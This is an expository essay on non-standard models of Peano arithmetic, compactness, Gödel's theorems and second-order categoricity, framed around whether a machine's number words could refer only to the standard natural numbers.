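# Can a learned system be made to intend the standard natural numbers?

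## What are non-standard numbers, and what is it to intend the standard ones?

The natural numbers are the numbers people count with: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the late nineteenth century, Giuseppe Peano and other mathematicians looked for a short list of rules from which the rest of arithmetic would follow. In 1934 the logician Thoralf Skolem showed that such rules, in the form logicians most often use, also hold in larger structures. These structures contain all the natural numbers plus extra elements, called non-standard numbers, that nobody could reach by counting.

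This seldom troubles working mathematicians, who assume that everyone means the ordinary numbers. It is less clear what we can assume about a machine. Its builders can give it axioms, worked examples, practice in counting, and perhaps a camera and some objects to count. Does any of that settle that its number words mean only 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on?

### Numerals, successor and the axioms

A numeral is a sign for a number. "7" and "VII" are two numerals for the same number. Logicians use only two signs, 0 and S, where S stands for "successor", the next number. So 1 is S0, 2 is SS0 and 3 is SSS0. The standard natural numbers are 0 and everything you can reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, and nothing else. The main difficulty is the word "finitely", which is hard to explain without already using numbers.

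*Maths in a minute*, an explainer from the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, describes the natural numbers for an imagined alien who has no instinct for them. It gives four of Peano's rules: 1 is a natural number, every natural number has a successor, no successor equals 1, and different numbers have different successors. (Logicians now usually start from 0.) These rules guarantee an unending line of numbers, but they also allow other things alongside it.

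*Logical Pinpointing*, a dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, posted in 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, shows how much else can fit the rules for 0 and successor. In it, a logician who has never heard of numbers keeps proposing structures that fit the description so far. Knowing only that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, the logician pictures two numbers that are each other's successor, so that SS0 = 0. The rule that 0 is not a successor removes this loop. The logician then proposes a loop that starts after 0, with SSS0 = S0, and the rule that no two numbers share a successor removes that. Even if we add the rule that 0 is the only number without a predecessor, there can be separate chains beside the one from 0, each of which either closes into a loop or runs on forever in both directions.

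Peano arithmetic (PA) also includes addition, multiplication and a principle of induction. It is a first-order theory, which means that "every" and "some" range only over numbers, not over collections of numbers. Below, ∀x means "for every x", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

- Zero is not a successor: ∀x ¬(Sx = 0).
- Numbers with the same successor are the same number: ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y).
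- Addition: ∀x (x + 0 = x), and ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)).
- Multiplication: ∀x (x · 0 = 0), and ∀x∀y (x · Sy = (x · y) + x).
- Induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it: (φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx))) → ∀x φ(x).

The last item is a template in which any formula of the language of arithmetic can take the place of φ. PA therefore has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but a simple program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

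Two plus two is computed as SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0. The same kind of steps gives every sum and product of particular numbers. Induction also rules out the loops. Let φ(x) be "x differs from Sx". It holds of 0, since 0 is not a successor. If it holds of x, it holds of Sx, because different numbers have different successors. So no number is its own successor. Similar arguments rule out loops of any given length, but induction does not rule out the chains that run forever in both directions.

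### Inside a non-standard model

In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. The structure consists of a collection of objects, together with a choice of which object "0" names and which operations S, + and · stand for. It does not matter what the objects are. For example, the even numbers are a model of PA if S means "add two" and multiplication is adjusted to match, because we can pair 0 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on, and the operations will agree under this pairing. Logicians call two structures that match in this way isomorphic. The same sentences are true in both, and someone trying to explain numbers to a machine doesn't need to care which of the two it has.

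A non-standard model has at least one element larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other standard number. The compactness theorem, a basic result about first-order logic, implies that such models exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* describe their structure. The notes cover models of true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the standard natural numbers, which includes far more than PA can prove. The notes' description of how the elements are ordered also holds for non-standard models of PA.

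The model begins with an exact copy of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The extra elements all come later, because it is a truth of arithmetic that anything less than 3 is 0, 1 or 2, and a similar truth holds for each ordinary number. Let *a* be one of the extra elements. Every number except 0 has an immediate predecessor, so there is an *a* − 1. It must also be non-standard, because adding 1 to an ordinary number gives another ordinary number. The same is true of *a* − 2, and so on down. So *a* belongs to a chain with no first or last member, ordered like the integers.

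The number 2*a* cannot belong to that chain. If it were *a* + 5, say, then *a* would be 5. So 2*a* has a chain of its own, above every *a* + *n* with *n* ordinary, and 3*a* has one higher still, while *a* · *a* is above all the ordinary multiples of *a*. There are chains below as well. Either *a* or *a* + 1 is even, and half of it is a non-standard number in a lower chain. Between the chains of *a* and 2*a* is the chain of a number roughly one and a half times *a*. In general there is another chain between any two, with no lowest chain and no highest:

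0, 1, 2, 3, …  …  *a* − 1, *a*, *a* + 1, …  …  2*a* − 1, 2*a*, 2*a* + 1, …

with infinitely many further chains in each gap. In a countable model, one whose elements can be matched one to one with the ordinary numbers, the chains come in the same order as the fractions. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that this fixes the order completely: any two countable non-standard models agree on it, although they may differ in how addition and multiplication work on the extra elements.

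Addition requires all these chains. Yudkowsky's follow-up of December 2012, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, opens with an unintended structure that satisfies the three rules about successor and consists of the ordinary numbers plus a single two-way chain. This structure is not a model of PA, because if *a* is in the chain, no element can be 2*a*.

The element *a* is even or odd, has a predecessor, and is the sum of four squares (as Lagrange proved of every natural number), so it would be a mistake to picture it as "infinity". No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the standard elements of the model. If one were, induction would apply to it, and since 0 is standard and the successor of a standard number is standard, every element would be standard, including *a*.

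### What "intend" can mean for a machine

People who ask whether a machine intends the standard numbers may mean different things. They may only want it to compute the right answers, such as 802 for 417 + 385. Anyone can test this behaviour, and a pocket calculator passes for numbers that fit on its display.

Or they may be asking what its words refer to. In MIT OpenCourseWare's example, "Fido" refers to a dog its owners have scratched behind the ears, and that contact helps explain why the name refers to that dog. For things further from experience, the contact is indirect: people have a theory that relates the unseen thing to things they do meet, and the word refers to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory. With numbers, there is almost no contact. People do count objects, but they use only numbers near the very beginning, which tells them little about the structure as a whole. What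 their number words refer to therefore depends almost entirely on the theory, which has non-standard models even if it is as strong as true arithmetic. The argument is about human speakers, but it doesn't depend on their being human.

A third concern is about goals. Suppose a system's task is to run only programs that stop after some number of steps. It is given a program that searches through all possible proofs from PA and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this program never stops. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. So adding "PA is inconsistent" to the axioms produces no contradiction, and the enlarged theory has a model. In that model, the program stops at some step, and the number of that step is non-standard because the program does not stop after any standard number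 of steps. If the system's goal concerned "numbers" of that kind, it could run the program and count the task as done properly.

Calculating correctly is different from referring to the numbers. A child who adds badly may still be talking about the numbers, and a calculator adds well although few people would say it means anything. Goals depend more closely on reference, because a system can hardly have a goal about the numbers if nothing inside it is about them.

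### Wrong somewhere, or right everywhere and still open

The attempt can also fail in two ways. One is a finite deviation, in which the rule departs from the intended one at some ordinary number. A famous example is the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", which departs from "plus" once the numbers to be added are large enough. A commenter under *Logical Pinpointing* imagined a deviation that depends on the number of uses, where 2 + 2 comes out as 4 the first trillion times people work it out and as 5 the next time. Another commenter replied that a calculation that gave 5 would not match the numbers, and was asked how anyone could tell.

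Any single deviation can be found, at least in principle, because it occurs at a definite place that someone will reach if they test long enough. Engineers can also look for it in the mechanism without waiting for a test to reach it. The axioms help too. Both 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 ≠ 5 can be derived from PA, so a system that reasoned correctly from PA would never accept that 2 + 2 = 5. But no one can finish testing, since for any finite set of tests there are rules that pass them all and go wrong only later.

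A system that interprets "number" as covering everything in the model where PA is inconsistent still gets every ordinary sum right. This interpretation is non-standard, meaning that it agrees with the intended one on every ordinary number but also includes non-standard numbers. Checking ordinary sums, even all infinitely many of them, could not distinguish the two interpretations, and the axioms of PA are true on both. Excluding the non-standard numbers requires something else, such as a stronger logic or a requirement that a machine be able to carry out the operations. Excluding them would not correct a system that drops a carry when the numbers get long.

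### The question as LessWrong put it

The machine version of the problem appears in *No coinductive datatype of integers*, which cousin_it posted on LessWrong no later than May 2011, while thinking about how to make machines understand the integers. (The discussion uses "integers" loosely for the natural numbers. A coinductive datatype is, roughly, one defined by what can be observed of its members.) The post contains a small theorem that, for any scheme for writing integers as strings of bits, there is an endless stream of bits on which the decoder never finishes. For example, if 0 is written "0", 1 is "10", 2 is "110" and so on, a decoder that receives only 1s waits forever, since the closing 0 might always come next.

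The post leaves the short proof to the reader. If infinitely many integers are still possible after some run of bits, the decoder cannot safely answer, and at least one of the two possible next bits again leaves infinitely many open. Always choosing such a bit produces an endless stream on which the decoder never answers. cousin_it concluded that anyone who defines an integer by what a program can observe of it lets in some non-standard ones. These only loosely resemble the non-standard numbers of logic. Removing one 1 from an endless stream of 1s leaves the same stream, so it would be its own successor, which PA forbids. A commenter objected that a person doing the same task would also get stuck, and would escape only by losing patience.

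When asked what success would look like, cousin_it gave the example of the Paris–Harrington theorem, a statement about finite sets that PA cannot prove but stronger theories can. cousin_it said that people come to regard the theorem as true of the integers, and that a machine should be able to do the same. A user called Sewing-Machine replied that computers can prove the theorem in a stronger system as easily as people can, that both can check the proof, and that neither can see that the theorem is true in any further sense. cousin_it accepted everything except the last claim. Better theorem-proving would not settle this disagreement, because the two already agreed about what machines can prove.

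The question came up again in 2012, in a LessWrong discussion of second-order logic, which allows "every" to range over collections as well as individual objects. One participant asked how a computer could understand integers the way people seem to, and thought it must be possible because people are not magical. Another saw no problem, since computers can prove whatever people can about the integers. Someone replied by asking how people come to believe that PA is about the integers and that PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is not. If PA is consistent, so is the other theory, and a computer can derive theorems from either. Appealing to a larger theory that contains PA, such as set theory, raises the same question about the larger theory, since people are not born believing that either.

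Calling the second theory wrong because PA is in fact consistent already relies on the notion of a standard number, which still needs explaining. "PA is consistent" means that no finite proof from the axioms ends in a contradiction, and a finite proof is one whose number of steps is a standard number.

Somebody in the discussion suggested that people learn mathematics like everything else, by rough inference from experience, and that a computer could do the same. The questioner thought this skipped the mysterious part, which is how a program would get from statistics to the axioms of PA. Another reply appealed to the simplest structure built from zero and successor. But even a program that reached the axioms, and rejected "PA is inconsistent" as firmly as any mathematician, would only have chosen the right theory. That doesn't single out the standard numbers, because even true arithmetic,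 which includes the negation of that sentence, has non-standard models.

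## Can first-order axioms single out the natural numbers?

First-order axioms can rule out some unwanted structures. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* describes the ordinary numbers with two additions beside them. One is a loop of three objects, A, B and C, in which C leads back to A. The other is a chain that runs forever in both directions. First-order axioms can remove the loop but not the chain.

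### Removing a loop

The language of arithmetic has no name for A, so "A does not exist" cannot be an axiom. The speakers instead need a formula that is true of A, B and C but false of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula x = SSSx works, since three steps from A lead back to A, whereas three steps from 5 lead to 8. They can then add the axiom that no x equals SSSx.

PA does not need a separate axiom to rule out loops. The induction that proves no number is its own successor also works with SSSx in place of Sx, which rules out loops of three objects, and with forty S's it rules out loops of forty.

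To remove the endless chain in this way, we would need a formula that is true of the chain's elements and false of every ordinary number. Each element of the chain differs from the ordinary numbers in having infinitely many numbers below it. For any n, we can write a formula for "at least n numbers lie below x", but that formula is also true of n and every ordinary number after it. Only the whole infinite list of these formulas describes the chain, and an axiom can't include them all because it is a single sentence of finite length.

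One of the speakers suggests a different rule, that there is no group of numbers in which every member is the successor of another member. This would remove both the loop and the chain, but because it is a rule about groups of numbers, it belongs to second-order logic, which the next section covers. The same speaker then hopes for a contradiction, because if one chain requires others above and below it, the requirements might keep growing until nothing can meet them. However, the requirements can all be met, so there is no contradiction.

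Logicians knew a simple case of this by the late 1920s. *Order type of non-standard models* (Urquhart 2003), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, translates a note about a seminar that Alfred Tarski led in Warsaw in 1927 and 1928. Tarski considered sentences whose only arithmetical symbol is "<". He found that exactly the same sentences are true of the natural numbers alone and of the natural numbers followed by chains that are endless in both directions, however those chains are ordered. Sentences that also use addition and multiplication can express far more, so it was still possible that an axiom using them would single out the natural numbers.

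### The compactness proof

First-order axioms cannot single out the natural numbers. This follows from the compactness theorem, by which a set of first-order sentences, even an infinite one, has a model if every finite subset of it has a model.

This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem (1930), which is a different result from his incompleteness theorems. It implies that if a set of first-order sentences has no model, we can derive a contradiction from it. The derivation has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many sentences from the set. Those sentences lead to a contradiction on their own, so they have no model either. So if every finite part of a set has a model, the whole set has one too.

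The proof that PA has a non-standard model takes four steps.

1. Add a new name, c, to the language of PA. So far nothing fixes which number it names.
2. Add infinitely many axioms about it: "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2", and so on, with one axiom for each ordinary number.
3. Take any finite part of the enlarged theory. It contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so there is a largest number that they mention, say 1,000. The standard numbers are a model of this part if we let c name 1,001.
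4. Every finite part therefore has a model, and by compactness the whole theory has one. In that model, c names something that is not 0, not 1, not 2, and not any other standard number.

No single choice of c works for all the finite parts. If c names 1,001, for example, the axiom "c is not 1,001" is false. The standard numbers are therefore never a model of the whole theory, so the model in step 4 must be a different structure. In that structure, c names a non-standard number, and every non-standard number is larger than all the standard ones.

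We can now drop the name c, and the structure is still a model of PA because all the axioms of PA are true in it. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) defines a non-standard model as one that is not isomorphic to the standard numbers. This structure meets the definition because any pairing that respects 0 and successor must pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1, and so on, which uses up all the standard numbers and leaves the extra element without a partner.

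The proof doesn't show what the model looks like, but Krajíček (2011) builds one directly, by a method called the ultrapower. Its elements are infinite sequences of ordinary numbers, which we add and multiply place by place. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … is larger than 5, 5, 5, … at all but the first six places, and larger than any other constant sequence at all but finitely many places. If we count one sequence as larger than another when it is larger at "most places", then 0, 1, 2, 3, … is larger than every ordinary number, so it is non-standard.

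We define "most" by a rule that decides, for every set of places, whether it counts as most of them. A set that leaves out only finitely many places must count. If two sets count, so must their overlap, and so must any larger set that contains one of them. For any set, either it or the set of remaining places must count, but not both. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at most places. Jerzy Łoś proved that a first-order statement about the sequences is true in the new structure exactly when it is true at most places. For example, 0, 1, 2, 3, … is an even number if the places with even entries count as most, and otherwise it is odd. Mathematicians can use a form of the axiom of choice to prove that such rules exist, but nobody can write one out explicitly.

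### Why more true axioms don't help

Step 3 used only the fact that PA's axioms are true of the standard numbers. The proof therefore also works for true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences true of the standard numbers, and the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present it in that form. The result is a non-standard model in which all of those sentences are true. Burgess (2012), in *Nonstandard Models*, a chapter of a standard logic textbook, calls this an easy application of compactness.

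So adding another axiom does not help. True arithmetic already contains every true axiom, and if we added a false one, the standard numbers would no longer be a model of the theory.

Enriching the language of arithmetic does not rule out models with extra elements. People's beliefs about numbers belong to a larger body of beliefs that also covers fractions, real numbers and sets, but MIT OpenCourseWare's notes point out that the same proof applies to the larger language. Adding a new word, "standard", with the axiom "every number is standard" does not help either. Each finite part of the theory is true of the ordinary numbers if "standard" applies to all of them, so by compactness the whole theory has a model with an extra element, and "standard" applies to that element too.

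First-order set theory doesn't single out the natural numbers either. It defines them as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, where "smallest" means that it is a subset of every other set of this kind. But some models of the theory have non-standard numbers. In these models, the collection of just the standard numbers is not one of the model's sets, so the smallest set of this kind includes non-standard numbers and still satisfies the definition.

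A reader who commented on *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* found it hard to give up the idea that counting up from 0 never reaches a non-standard number. The axiom "every number can be reached from 0 by adding 1 some number of times" doesn't capture this idea, because it is also true in non-standard models. The number of times can be any of the model's numbers, including a non-standard number c, and adding 1 to 0 a total of c times gives c. To rule this out, we would have to say that the number of times is finite in the ordinary sense, which is what we were trying to define.

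### What Skolem proved, and what he took for granted

The first proof, in Skolem (1934), *Über die Nicht-charakterisierbarkeit der Zahlenreihe mittels endlich oder abzählbar unendlich vieler Aussagen*, was harder and did not use compactness. It showed that no finite or countably infinite set of first-order statements, whose variables range only over numbers, can characterise the sequence of numbers. Skolem constructed a structure that is not isomorphic to the numbers but in which every first-order truth of arithmetic holds. Tennant (1997), in *correction of dates re Skolem*, another mailing-list post, reports that the logicians Harvey Friedman and Solomon Feferman had recognised the method as a special case of the ultraproduct, the general form of the ultrapower. The ultraproduct also yields the compactness theorem directly, without appeal to formal proofs.

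Even Gödel seems to have missed how much Skolem had shown. He reviewed a 1933 version of the result and remarked that his own incompleteness theorem already implied that no axiom system could characterise the numbers. Urquhart (2003) notes in *History of nonstandard models of PA* that Gödel did not mention in the review that Skolem's result is stronger, since it covers the set of all true sentences. He also did not mention that the result follows easily from compactness, which he had proved in 1930.

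Skolem took the non-standard models of arithmetic to show that the axioms are inadequate to single out the natural numbers. One might instead suspect from the theorem that there are no unique standard numbers, only many structures with equal claims to the name. Skolem did reason somewhat like this about sets. He had shown that if the axioms of set theory have a model, they have a countable one, even though the axioms imply that uncountable sets exist. He took this to support his doubts about sets that are uncountable in any absolute sense.

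Gaifman defends this difference in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*. Skolem's theorem takes the system of natural numbers for granted, because it compares the new structure with that system. Gaifman argues that the existence of non-standard models is no reason to doubt that there is a single standard structure, though there may be other reasons. The compactness proof supports this, since Step 3 uses the standard numbers as a model and the notion of a finite part depends on the ordinary meaning of "finite". The theorem shows that no set of first-order sentences singles out the standard numbers, so a machine that means those numbers must do so in some other way.

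### Models in which PA is inconsistent

Gödel's incompleteness theorem provides non-standard models of another sort. To obtain them, we have to express "PA is consistent" as a sentence about numbers.

A proof is a list of formulas, and each formula is a list of symbols, so we can code a proof as a number. One method uses prime numbers. To code the list 3, 7, 1, 4, we raise the first four primes to those powers and multiply the results: 2³ · 3⁷ · 5¹ · 7⁴ = 210,039,480. Since every number has only one factorisation into primes, we can recover the list from the product. Gödel showed how to write a formula of arithmetic, with variables x and y, that is true when y codes a proof of the sentence coded by x. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto call this formula Proof(x, y). We can then express "PA is consistent" as the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA.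 Logicians write this sentence as Con(PA).

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence expressing its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA together with the negation of Con(PA) therefore has a model, in which some number *p* codes a "proof" of 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, *p* must be non-standard. No ordinary number then codes a proof of 0 = 1, and we can confirm this for each one by calculation. PA is strong enough to reproduce each of these calculations, so it proves that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on. These statements are therefore true in every model of PA. Every step of the "proof" that *p* codes is correct as the formula defines it, but the number of symbols in it is also non-standard, so nobody could write it down, even with unlimited time and paper.

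The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng presents a small paradox about this theory, PA together with the negation of Con(PA), which we can call T. One of T's axioms is that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. Since anything provable in PA is also provable in T, we can derive in T that T has such a proof too. T is therefore consistent, even though we can prove in T that it is inconsistent. These facts are compatible because we derive in T only that *some* number codes a proof of a contradiction, and no standard natural number does.

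*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* makes the same point about computer programs. If a program stops at step 97, we can prove this from the axioms by following it for 97 steps, and every model contains the number 97. If it never stops, there may be no proof that it runs forever, because in some models it may stop at a non-standard number. A commenter asked whether the formula for "this program stops" is still about programs in such a model, and another replied that in a sense it isn't. The formula means that some number codes a complete record of a run that ends, and in a non-standard model that record can have a non-standard length. To talk only about real programs, we would have to exclude such records, and first-order axioms cannot do that.

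### Models that disagree and models that agree

The two sorts of model also differ in which programs stop. One commenter in the discussion correctly pointed out that in the ultrapower, no program can stop at a non-standard step without also stopping at an ordinary one. The ultrapower is a model of true arithmetic, so if a program never really stops, the sentence "this program never stops" is true in it. But in a model where "PA is inconsistent" is true, the program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 stops at a non-standard step.

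Models of PA that disagree with the standard numbers about some sentences still agree with them about many others. *Second-Order Logic*, a later dialogue in Yudkowsky's series, points out that every model of PA has infinitely many primes. Further axioms can settle the disagreements one at a time. Adding Con(PA) to PA, for example, rules out every model in which PA is inconsistent. But the new theory cannot prove its own consistency, so we need another axiom, and then another. *Nonstandard Models of PA* (Gitman, 2012) gives the general result that any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a computer can list leaves some sentence undecided. True arithmetic leaves nothing undecided, so no program can list it. A machine can only be given axioms as a finite list or a program that generates them, so it cannot be given axioms that settle every sentence correctly.

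Even a complete list of axioms would not single out the natural numbers, so incompleteness is not the whole problem. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that a computer can list axioms that settle every sentence about addition alone. Those axioms still have non-standard models, and we can describe one fully. Its elements are pairs (q, z), where q is 0 or a positive fraction and z is a whole number, which may be negative unless q is 0. To add two pairs, add the first parts and then the second parts. The ordinary number 7 is the pair (0, 7). The pair (1, 0) is larger than every ordinary number, and it is even, because it is (½, 0) + (½, 0). Every sentence about addition that is true of the ordinary numbers is true of these pairs. A theorem by Stanley Tennenbaum shows that non-standard models are much harder to build when multiplication is included, and a later section asks whether that helps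 a machine.

If a system's number words fit a model of PA in which Con(PA) is false, we could in principle find out by asking it about Con(PA), and we could correct it by adding Con(PA) as an axiom. But if they fit a nonstandard model of true arithmetic, no question in the language of arithmetic would reveal this, because the system could answer every such question correctly.

### Overspill

In a non-standard model, no formula is true of exactly the standard numbers, because induction rules it out. So any formula that is true of every standard number is also true of some non-standard number. Richard Kaye, in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, calls this Robinson's overspill lemma. It also holds for formulas that mention particular elements of the model, since the induction axioms cover that case.

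To see how it works, choose a non-standard number *d* and consider the formula x · x < *d*. It is true of every standard x, because the square of a standard number is standard and therefore smaller than *d*. It is false when x is *d* itself. Where does it stop being true? It follows from PA that there is a largest number whose square is less than *d*. Call it *r*. If *r* were standard, *r* + 1 would be standard too, and its square would also be less than *d*, so *r* would not be the largest. Hence *r* is non-standard. In the ultrapower, for instance, if *d* is the sequence 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, … then *r* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, …

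The formula is thus true of all the standard numbers and some non-standard ones, and fails only after *r*. Any formula that is true of 0 and false of some later number behaves similarly. By induction, there is a first number at which it fails, and so a last number before that failure. The standard numbers have no last member, so the numbers before the first failure can't be exactly the standard ones.

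If a property definable in arithmetic holds of infinitely many standard numbers, even if not all of them, it also holds of some non-standard ones. For example, there are infinitely many standard primes, so for every standard x, some prime is larger than x. By overspill, this is also true of some non-standard x, and a prime larger than that x must itself be non-standard. The same argument works for any other such property.

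Any formula that is true of every non-standard number is also true of every ordinary number beyond a certain point, because if it were false of infinitely many ordinary numbers, it would also be false of some non-standard one. If we used the negation of such a formula as an axiom, as the speakers did with x = SSSx, we would therefore exclude all but finitely many of the ordinary numbers.

A formula might still be true of some extra elements and of no ordinary number. Adding the axiom that nothing satisfies the formula would then exclude the model. When PA is inconsistent in the model, for example, "x codes a proof of 0 = 1" is true of *p* and of no ordinary number, and the axiom that nothing satisfies it is Con(PA). In a model of true arithmetic, there is no such formula. If a formula of arithmetic is true of an extra element, then "some number satisfies this formula" is true in the model.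 The same sentence must be true of the standard numbers, so some ordinary number satisfies the formula too.

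## Can a stronger logic single out the natural numbers?

Non-standard models can satisfy all of PA's induction axioms because no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the standard numbers. Second-order logic also has variables for collections of numbers, so one axiom can replace PA's infinite list:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(Sy))) → ∀y X(y)).

X(y) means that y belongs to the collection X. According to the axiom, any collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. The axiom applies to all collections, including those that no formula describes. In a structure with extra chains, the elements reachable from 0 form a collection that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but none of the elements in the extra chains, so the axiom is false in that structure.

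The only other axioms we need are that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. Yudkowsky points out in *Logical Pinpointing* that we don't need axioms for addition. A second-order sentence can begin "for every relation that works like addition", so we can turn any claim about sums into a claim about all such relations.

### Dedekind's proof

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind had the main idea by 1888. Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, quote a letter in which he explained it to a critic. A system that contains the numbers might also contain "alien intruders", extra elements that have successors of their own. To exclude them, Dedekind considered every collection that contains the starting element and the successor of each of its members, and kept only the elements that all these collections share. This removes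 the intruders because at least one of the collections doesn't contain them. He didn't simply require that every number be reachable from the start in a finite number of steps, because he saw that this was circular.

He then proved that any two such structures match. Let them be N, with 0 and S, and N′, with 0′ and S′.

1. Pair 0 with 0′. Whenever x has a partner x′, pair Sx with S′x′. Make no other pairs.
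2. Consider the elements of N that have exactly one partner. 0 is one of them, because it is not a successor and so gets no partner except 0′. If x is one of them, so is Sx, because no other element has the same successor. By induction in N, every element of N has exactly one partner.
3. The same argument in N′ shows that every element of N′ is the partner of exactly one element of N.

The pairing respects 0 and successor, so the two structures are isomorphic. The second-order axioms are therefore categorical, meaning all their models have the same structure.

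This proof fails for PA at step 2. If N is non-standard and N′ is standard, the elements of N that have partners are exactly its standard elements. No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly these elements, so PA has no induction axiom for them.

The proof needs only weak assumptions about collections. Maddy and Väänänen cite a result by Stephen Simpson and Keita Yokoyama that a system weaker than PA is enough. But to use the theorem to single out the numbers, a speaker must already understand "all collections of numbers", and Gruza and Łełyk (2025), in *Definiteness properties of first-order schemes*, note that this is a much richer structure than the numbers themselves. Dedekind instead wanted to show that arithmetic needs no intuitions about space or time, and Maddy and Väänänen think he succeeded, but giving a machine the concept of number takes more than that.

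### Why no proof system is complete

All models of the second-order axioms have the same structure, so each sentence of arithmetic is either true in all of them or false in all of them. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But either the conjecture or its negation is true in every model of the three axioms, and in that sense follows from them.

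A machine cannot derive everything that follows from the second-order axioms of arithmetic. If it had rules that did this, with proofs that a program could check, the program could go through all possible proofs and list every truth of arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives this as the reason why second-order logic has no counterpart to Gödel's completeness theorem.

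The previous section's proof that PA has non-standard models used no special feature of first-order logic except compactness. Speitel's *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy* (2024) reports that no logic with this property can characterise the natural numbers. Any logic whose finite proofs capture every consequence is compact, for the same reason that first-order logic is. So if a logic can single out the natural numbers, no system of finite proofs can capture all its consequences.

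Suppose a machine reasons correctly in second-order logic, and someone introduces the name c from that proof and tells the machine, one sentence at a time, that c is a number, that c is not 0, that c is not 1, and so on. The machine will never derive a contradiction, because only the full infinite list is impossible to satisfy, and at any point the machine has received only finitely many sentences.

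### Henkin's models

In 1950 the logician Leon Henkin found an interpretation of second-order logic for which the usual proof rules are complete. A Henkin model consists of a domain of objects and a list of the collections, relations and functions on that domain that the second-order variables can stand for. The list may leave some out, but it must include everything that a second-order formula can define and satisfy a version of the axiom of choice. If it leaves nothing out, the model is called "full". Dedekind's theorem applies only to full models. Henkin proved that the rules derive a sentence from the axioms exactly when that sentence is true in every Henkin model of the axioms.

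Since the rules are complete for Henkin models, compactness holds again, and some Henkin models of arithmetic contain non-standard numbers. For example, take a model of set theory with non-standard numbers, like those in the previous section. Its numbers, together with the sets, relations and functions on them that belong to the model, form a Henkin model. Second-order induction is true in this Henkin model. The collection of standard numbers would be a counterexample, but it is not one of the Henkin model's sets.

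No axiom can rule out an incomplete list of collections. For example, "for every collection X, there is a collection Y with the same members" is true however much the list leaves out, because both variables range over that same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that no second-order sentence is true in exactly the full models, which are those whose list includes every collection of the model's objects.

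We can also rewrite the whole theory in many-sorted first-order logic, which has several sorts of variable. In the simplest case, lower-case letters stand for numbers and upper-case letters for collections, which we treat as another sort of object. A relation symbol connects a number to the collections it belongs to, and first-order axioms describe how collections behave.

The designers of one machine might mean its capital letters to cover all possible collections, while the designers of another mean them to cover only the objects of a second sort. If the two machines have the same axioms and rules, they produce the same proofs, line for line, so the difference in intention doesn't affect anything the machines do.

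With the second-order axioms and the usual rules for collections, a machine can derive Con(PA), which it cannot derive from PA alone. But first-order set theory can also prove Con(PA), along with the consistency of the second-order axioms. *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (Väänänen 2012) compares the two as foundations for mathematics and concludes that it is very difficult to see any real difference between them.

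### "Just more theory"

In 1980, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that using second-order notation does not fix its intended interpretation, because the notation also has Henkin models (quoted in Button and Walsh, *Structure and Categoricity*, 2015). He thought that we would have to credit the mind with "special powers" for grasping second-order notions to insist on the full interpretation.

A speaker might try to exclude the other interpretations by saying, "By all collections, I really mean all of them." A sceptic can take "really all" to mean all the collections in a Henkin model, and the sentence is true on that reading too. The speaker can define "really", but that definition, like any further explanation, is "just more theory" that the sceptic can reinterpret.

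Putnam argued in the same way about ordinary words. Suppose there are exactly as many cats as cherries. We can pair each cat with a cherry and reinterpret every other word to fit, so that all true sentences stay true while "cat" refers to cherries. One objection is that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word "cat". Putnam replied that we can reinterpret "cause" too. Many philosophers, including David Lewis, have rejected this reply. They hold that causation itself connects the word to cats, and that reinterpreting the word "cause" does not change that connection.

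This is a good reply about cats, but numbers don't cause anyone to use number words, and Button and Walsh point out that it is much less obvious what could take the place of causation for them. Yudkowsky's appeal to physical time, which a later section examines, is one attempt to find a substitute. Without a substitute, another sentence about what a machine's symbols mean only gives the machine another string to manipulate.

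Some philosophers also argue that the sceptic's position undermines itself. When a sceptic describes a non-standard model and we understand the description, we have already distinguished that model from the one we meant. Timothy Bays has also noted that first-order logic itself depends on the notion of finiteness, because its formulas can be any finite length but not infinite. So a sceptic who uses first-order model theory to question our grasp of "finite" relies on that same grasp.

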